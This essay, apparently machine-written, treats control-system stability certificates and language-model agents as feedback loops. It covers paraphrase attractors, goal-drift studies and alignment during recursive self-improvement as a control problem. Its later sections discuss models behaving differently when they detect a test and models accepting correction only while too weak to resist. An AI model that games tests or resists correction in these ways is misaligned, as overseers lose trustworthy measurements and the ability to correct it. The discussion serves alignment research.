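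The model used in a stability proof can be far from the real machine. For the competition's quadrotor, the designers kept the benchmark simple by replacing the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them. A stability proof for that system applies to the approximation, and extends to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

Wei and colleagues explain how to include such a bound. If the model's error at each state is at most ε(x), the proof treats it as a disturbance, and V must decrease even under the worst disturbance of that size. A policy that reacts more strongly can make the error larger. In the scalar example, suppose the effects of the state and the action are known to within 0.02 and 0.05, respectively. With a policy of slope 0.5, the error is at most (0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5)·|x| = 0.045·|x|. The proof then requires 0.745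 + 0.1x² < 1, which shrinks the certified region from |x| < 1.73 to |x| < 1.60. If the error bound holds with only 95% confidence, the conclusion also holds with only 95% confidence.

### Certificates for a changing environment

To cover a changing environment, the designer requires V to decrease for every value of the parameters in a chosen range. If the 1.2 in the cubic example becomes a, the condition for V = x² is

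(a − 0.5) + 0.1x² < 1, or |x| < √(10·(1.5 − a)),

for a ≥ 0.5. The limit is 2 at a = 1.1 and 1 at a = 1.4. If a can be anywhere between those values, the certified region is |x| < 1. Unlike a stability margin, this guarantee covers large deviations. It also holds however quickly a changes, because x² falls at every step, as with a common Lyapunov function for a switched system.

Persistent disturbances shrink the region where x² is certain to fall from both sides. With a = 1.2 and an extra push of at most 0.1 per step, that region includes only values of |x| between 0.35 and 1.53. The loop recovers from any deviation below 1.53, but it is only guaranteed to end up within about 0.35 of the target. If the push can exceed 0.2, no region is left.

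The certificate also takes longer to verify, because the verifier generally has to split the range of each uncertain parameter as well as the state variables. A quadrotor with six state variables and two uncertain parameters therefore has eight dimensions to split, as many as the robot arm that took 9.5 hours. For the continuous-time systems that Wei and colleagues study, the verifier can avoid splitting the parameter ranges if the equations of motion are linear in the parameters. The rate of change of V is then also linear in the parameters, so its worst value is at a corner of the parameter range and the verifier has to test only the corners. With ten parameters, however, there are 1,024 corners.

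Requiring one V for all parameter values can also reject a good policy. No single function works for both A₁ and A₂, but this matters only if the environment may switch between them. If it never switches, a separate function for each is enough to prove stability.

### Certificates and large-scale testing

Ladner and colleagues argue that formal guarantees are essential for certifying safety-critical systems. The strongest reason is that tests can miss failures that occur only in a narrow region of the state space, as in Beer's simulated agent, or only after a large disturbance, as in the governor with dry friction. A valid certificate rules out both kinds of failure throughout the region it covers.

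The case for testing is strongest where nobody has a good model, for example when a legged robot slips on loose ground, because testing requires no equations. If 3,000 independent runs all succeed, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That estimate applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. Testing on the real machine can also expose errors in the model. For the racing drones, a proof based on the unvaried simulator could have been as misleading as the simulated reward was.

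On present evidence, it is reasonable to require a Lyapunov certificate for a control loop with up to about six state variables and a measured bound on the model's error, since verification takes minutes and catches failures that tests can miss. For a humanoid, the same requirement would either rule out the policy or encourage engineers to prove stability for a model too simple to be useful. Testing a humanoid under varied conditions is more informative, though it can miss rare failures.

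An engineer can also combine the two methods by computing V at each step of a real test and comparing its change with the limit in the proof. If V rises where the proof requires it to fall, the model or the disturbance bound is wrong, and the machine can switch to a simpler backup policy before it leaves the certified region.

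## Language-model agents as feedback systems

A language-model agent is a policy whose observations and actions are mostly text. The model reads a text, called its context, and writes a continuation. Part of the continuation may be a command to a tool, such as a search engine or a trading account. Software then adds the tool's output to the context before the model writes again. The model's weights usually stay fixed during a task, so the context serves as the policy's memory.

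With fixed weights, the probability of each possible next word depends only on the context. The joint state therefore consists of the context, any notes or files that the agent can reread, and the condition of whatever its tools act on. The notes may matter a great deal. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a test in which models run a simulated start-up, only 3 of 12 models increased their starting capital, and use of a scratchpad was the strongest single predictor of success. (This is only a correlation, since better models may simply take more notes.)

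A context normally grows with every turn, so the full state of a conversation cannot repeat until old text drops out. When researchers report that a conversation has settled, they mean that some summary of it, such as its style or meaning, has settled.

### Agents that can change their own controllers

Eslami and Yu propose a state for agents that control physical systems. It contains the physical state, the agent's memory, the controller's adjustable parameters, the choice of controller, how the agent's components connect, and the current goal. Their equations contain delays, so a complete state would also have to include the recent past, back to the longest delay.

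They define agency as the authority to change parts of the controller during operation. A thermostat with one fixed rule is autonomous, because it runs without help, but has no agency in this sense. Their five levels are cumulative:

| Level | What the agent can change | Resulting system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Varies over time |
| 3 | Also which controller or tool it uses | Switches between rules |
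| 4 | Also how its components connect | Jumps between structures |
| 5 | Also its goals and the design of its controllers | Jumps between structures while its goals evolve |

For example, a level 3 agent might call a trajectory planner whenever it predicts a large tracking error. A level 4 agent could also insert a state estimator before the planner.

### The stability budget

Each of these powers can destabilise a loop, and Eslami and Yu combine them in one condition. Let V be a Lyapunov function that shrinks at a rate of at least γ when nothing in the controller changes and there is no delay. Their condition for stability is

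γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + ln(ν₁)/T₁ + ln(ν₂)/T₂.

Here ρ is the fastest rate at which the parameters adapt, η is the fastest rate at which goals and designs change, and τ is the total delay from sensing, reasoning and tools. The constants L₁, L₂ and β convert these into reductions in the decay rate. Each change of controller can multiply V by up to ν₁, and these changes are T₁ apart on average. The corresponding values for changes of structure are ν₂ and T₂.

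The two logarithmic terms come from the average dwell-time bound, rewritten for continuous time. Eslami and Yu call the condition a stability budget because all five terms on the right count against the same γ. An agent that adapts faster has to switch less often, and one that waits longer for its tools has to adapt more slowly and switch less often.

An agent that always picks the controller that currently looks best can switch too often to stay within this budget. One remedy is hysteresis, in which the agent switches only when the evidence for the other controller passes a threshold h. If the score that measures this evidence changes by at most M per second, successive switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart.

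The theorem behind the full budget has two conditions that conflict when a fixed parameter is nonzero. V must be at least a fixed multiple of the squared size of the whole state, including the parameters and goals, and it must keep shrinking at rate γ while the parameters and goals stay fixed. A nonzero parameter prevents this because it keeps V from shrinking to zero. If V measures only the physical state and the memory, the conflict goes away and the proof still gives the same budget, but it shows only that the physical state and memory settle, not that the goals do.

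### What the simulations test

Eslami and Yu's simulations use a system with two physical variables and two controllers, each of which keeps the system stable when used alone. They first varied the time between switches and the delay. With no delay, γ = 0.609 and ν = 2.2, the theory predicts stability if switches are more than ln(2.2)/0.609 = 1.30 seconds apart. The observed boundary is about 1.2 seconds in the paper's text but about 1.35 seconds in a figure caption. The boundary rose as the delay increased.

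They then combined adaptation, delay and switching in two runs:

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| Time between switches | 4.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Delay | 0.03 s | 0.20 s |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Left from γ = 0.609 | +0.217 | −4.662 |

These runs are weak evidence for the combined budget. In the unstable run, switching alone requires more than three times the available margin. The published equation for the physical variables also omits the adapted parameter, so adaptation could not have affected those variables.

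The value of γ is doubtful too. It is the slowest decay rate of one controller's matrix, but the simulated system adds a delayed term to that matrix. When the delay is zero, the two matrices add, and the slowest deviation decays at 0.102 per second. V is proportional to the square of the deviation, so it cannot shrink faster than 0.204 per second. Using γ = 0.204 changes the stable run's margin from +0.217 to −0.188, even though the run converged. This does not contradict the theorem, because meeting the budget is sufficient but not necessary, but the sign of the margin did not predict the outcome.

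Eslami and Yu's proofs concern a modelled physical system. They set the ambiguity of language to zero and used no language model in the simulations. They acknowledge that the constants may be hard to bound when a language model makes the decisions. For text, researchers have so far had to run the loop and observe what happens.

### Models that read their own output

In the simplest loop, the model's only input is its previous output. That text is the system's whole state, so the loop can reach a true fixed point or cycle.

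In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one two steps earlier more than the one just before it. The researchers scored this resemblance from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical wording. In English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. Comparisons of all 15 versions show the alternation, which the score alone cannot establish because a text that stopped changing would also score 1. The alternation persisted when the researchers switched between four prompts or four models at successive steps.

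Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to the reversibility of paraphrasing, since the original is also a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. Repeated translation back and forth gave a similar score, 0.87. Their procedure also favoured repetition because it kept the most probable of ten candidates at each step.

The instruction can affect a loop's behaviour more than the model does. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran one small model in a loop for 50 steps, starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." When the model was told to make the sentence more fluent, the meaning stayed in one narrow region from about step 21. When it was told to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, the meaning kept moving and formed no cluster. Tacheny measured similarity of meaning, so a two-step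 cycle in wording like the one Wang and colleagues found could look like a single resting point. The experiment also used only one starting sentence, so it cannot show whether nearby starts converge.

### Models that talk to each other

Conversations between models can also drift towards similar endings. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes Anthropic's 2025 report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to highly compressed, symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds to the other's positive tone with a slightly stronger one, which would correspond to a factor above 1 in the scalar loop.

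Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started in a shared region of this space and moved towards a different region for each model. Selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds.

A value above 1 on their main measure does not establish separation, although they interpret it that way. The measure divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's endings. Because the numerator includes both models' spreads, the value exceeds 1 even if the models end in exactly the same region. Two identical sets of endings would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

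When two different models debated, their endings were on average 23.6% closer together than the endings of their self-debates. Claude Haiku moved an average of 27% of the way along the line from its own self-debate ending to its partner's, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also commented more often on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does. Random variation between runs would also produce some apparent movement, so a second self-debate would be a useful baseline.

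To establish that these regions are attractors, researchers would have to disturb a conversation that had reached one and check whether it returned.

### Drift from a goal

An agent can drift from its goal because its earlier actions remain in its context, in the world or in both. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested drifted to some degree when running a simulated investment fund over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

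*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The instructions told each agent to maximise profit, while messages from colleagues and others pressed it to reduce emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted and the newer models kept almost exactly to the goal. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal within ten steps.

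A model can hold its target from a clean start but fail to recover from a bad one, like any feedback loop with a limited region of attraction. Some of the drift was also in the environment. In a related test where the goal changed partway, several models invested new money correctly but did not sell the old shares, which an analysis of the text alone would miss.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a task much like the governor's. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a level that also changed at random, falling by one unit per step on average. Both models usually kept a single level near its target. With two independent levels, they often controlled both for a while and then let one drift far from its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets until about step 41, then kept adding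 to one that was already too high, which ended 227 units above target. In another, its additions grew by five at a time to 325, and the level ended 10,978 units too high.

The environment does not amplify errors here, so the growth must come from the policy. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models began to continue the pattern of their own past actions, which stayed in the context. The task does not require that history, so removing it would test their explanation. If they are right, the runaway growth should stop.

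Other evidence suggests that drift can level off. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, given the same goal and conversation. The change in this divergence, D, from one turn to the next was fitted as a + bD. A negative b implies a pull towards an equilibrium at −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4, and reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6.

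However, a negative b is only weak evidence of such a pull. If D rose steadily and each measurement contained independent noise, b would still tend to be negative, because high readings would tend to precede smaller increases. The measured divergences stayed within a narrow range, but the measurements covered only about ten turns. GPT-4.1 is also only a reference point, so low divergence from it does not show that a reply is correct. Separate evidence suggests that reminders help, since another model that judged the replies rated those given with reminders 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale.

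### Alignment as a control problem

If reminders can correct drift within a conversation, developers might also correct a model's values as the model changes. In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, Millidge (2025) argues that they could do this during recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Some arguments that alignment is nearly impossible assume that developers must specify an AI's values perfectly before this process begins. Millidge compares this to sending a rocket to Mars by choosing the perfect launch angle, whereas real spacecraft measure and correct their course on the way.

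In this feedback system, the sensors are safety evaluations and tools that interpret a network's internal activity. The actuators are methods such as further training and direct changes to that activity. The starting model doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough for corrections to work. Delay is dangerous in any loop, but Millidge points out that developers could avoid much of it by pausing after each round of improvement until the tests are complete.

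Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues more broadly that alignment research should adopt formal control theory. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to society, each with its own measurements and controls. His worked example links two of them. Training adjusts a list of weights w, random noise disturbs them, and a single test score y measures the resulting behaviour:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise, y(t) = c·w(t) + noise.

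A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a linear-quadratic regulator chooses the correction u. Perrier presents the combination as provably optimal, but Doyle showed with a counterexample that this kind of optimality does not guarantee any stability margin.

The example also has a problem if there are two weights and the score depends only on the first. The score then contains no information about the second weight, so the controller cannot correct the random changes that noise makes to it. With noise of typical size 1 in each round, the second weight will typically be about 10 away from its starting value after 100 rounds. Perrier's steady filter does not exist in this case. Developers can read the weights of a real network directly, but they face a similar problem with any behaviour that their tests do not measure.

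### Objections and replies

#### No agreed state or distance

Tacheny notes that the usual stability theorems require conditions that nobody can verify for a model rewriting text, such as a limit on how fast the output changes with the input. The numbers that represent a text's meaning are also not its state, because "Sell the shares" and "Do not sell the shares" may have similar representations but lead to opposite actions.

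Perrier replies that control theory has methods for uncertain and partly observed systems, and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. The methods can do this, but they require a bound on the model's error, which none of these experiments provides.

#### No measurable target

A reader of Millidge's post objected that developers have only a vague idea of the target and no reliable way to measure a model's distance from it. Feedback based on a faulty measure will steer the model towards whatever that measure rewards, and if developers had a reliable one, they could train on it directly and would hardly need control theory. Perrier responds that this problem affects every method that optimises an objective, and that robust methods can allow for errors in the objective. His response defends control theory against the charge that it is worse than other approaches, but it does not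 give developers a reliable measure.

The objection is weaker for narrow targets. An investment fund's holdings or the number of failed safety tests can be measured, and a controller can act on them even if nobody can define good values in general.

#### Sensors that the system can influence

Unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, a capable model might behave differently when it detects a test. Let x be the model's real deviation from the intended behaviour, and suppose that tests measure a deviation of only x − m. A controller with an integrator will bring the measured deviation to zero, which leaves x equal to m. If m grows as models improve, the real deviation grows while the models keep passing the tests.

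Millidge expects a model that starts out well aligned to help with its own correction, or at least not to work against it. Another reader replied that pessimists think early models already have the wrong goals and accept correction only because they are too weak to resist. If so, behavioural tests would find little to correct. Developers have full access to a network's internal activity, and reading its goals from that activity could settle the matter, but Millidge concedes that doing so will probably require significant advances in interpretability.

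#### Behaviour that changes with the model

Measurements from one model may not apply to another. When Menon and colleagues reversed an agent's instructions after 15 steps, the GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal, Qwen3-235B did not, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only when it reasoned before answering. Self-improvement could bring larger changes, and a reader of Millidge's post objected that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of that process.

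Millidge argues that a controller needs only a rough model, as long as its corrections push in the right direction. But as with the steam engine, the strength of the correction also matters. Suppose each round of retraining removes 80% of the deviation in the current model. If a later model responds 2.6 times as strongly, the same procedure multiplies the deviation by −1.08, so the deviation changes sign and grows with every round.

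Pausing between rounds does not prevent this, but it gives developers time to measure how strongly the new model responds to correction. They could apply a small correction to each new model and check its effect on tests not used in training before choosing the full correction.
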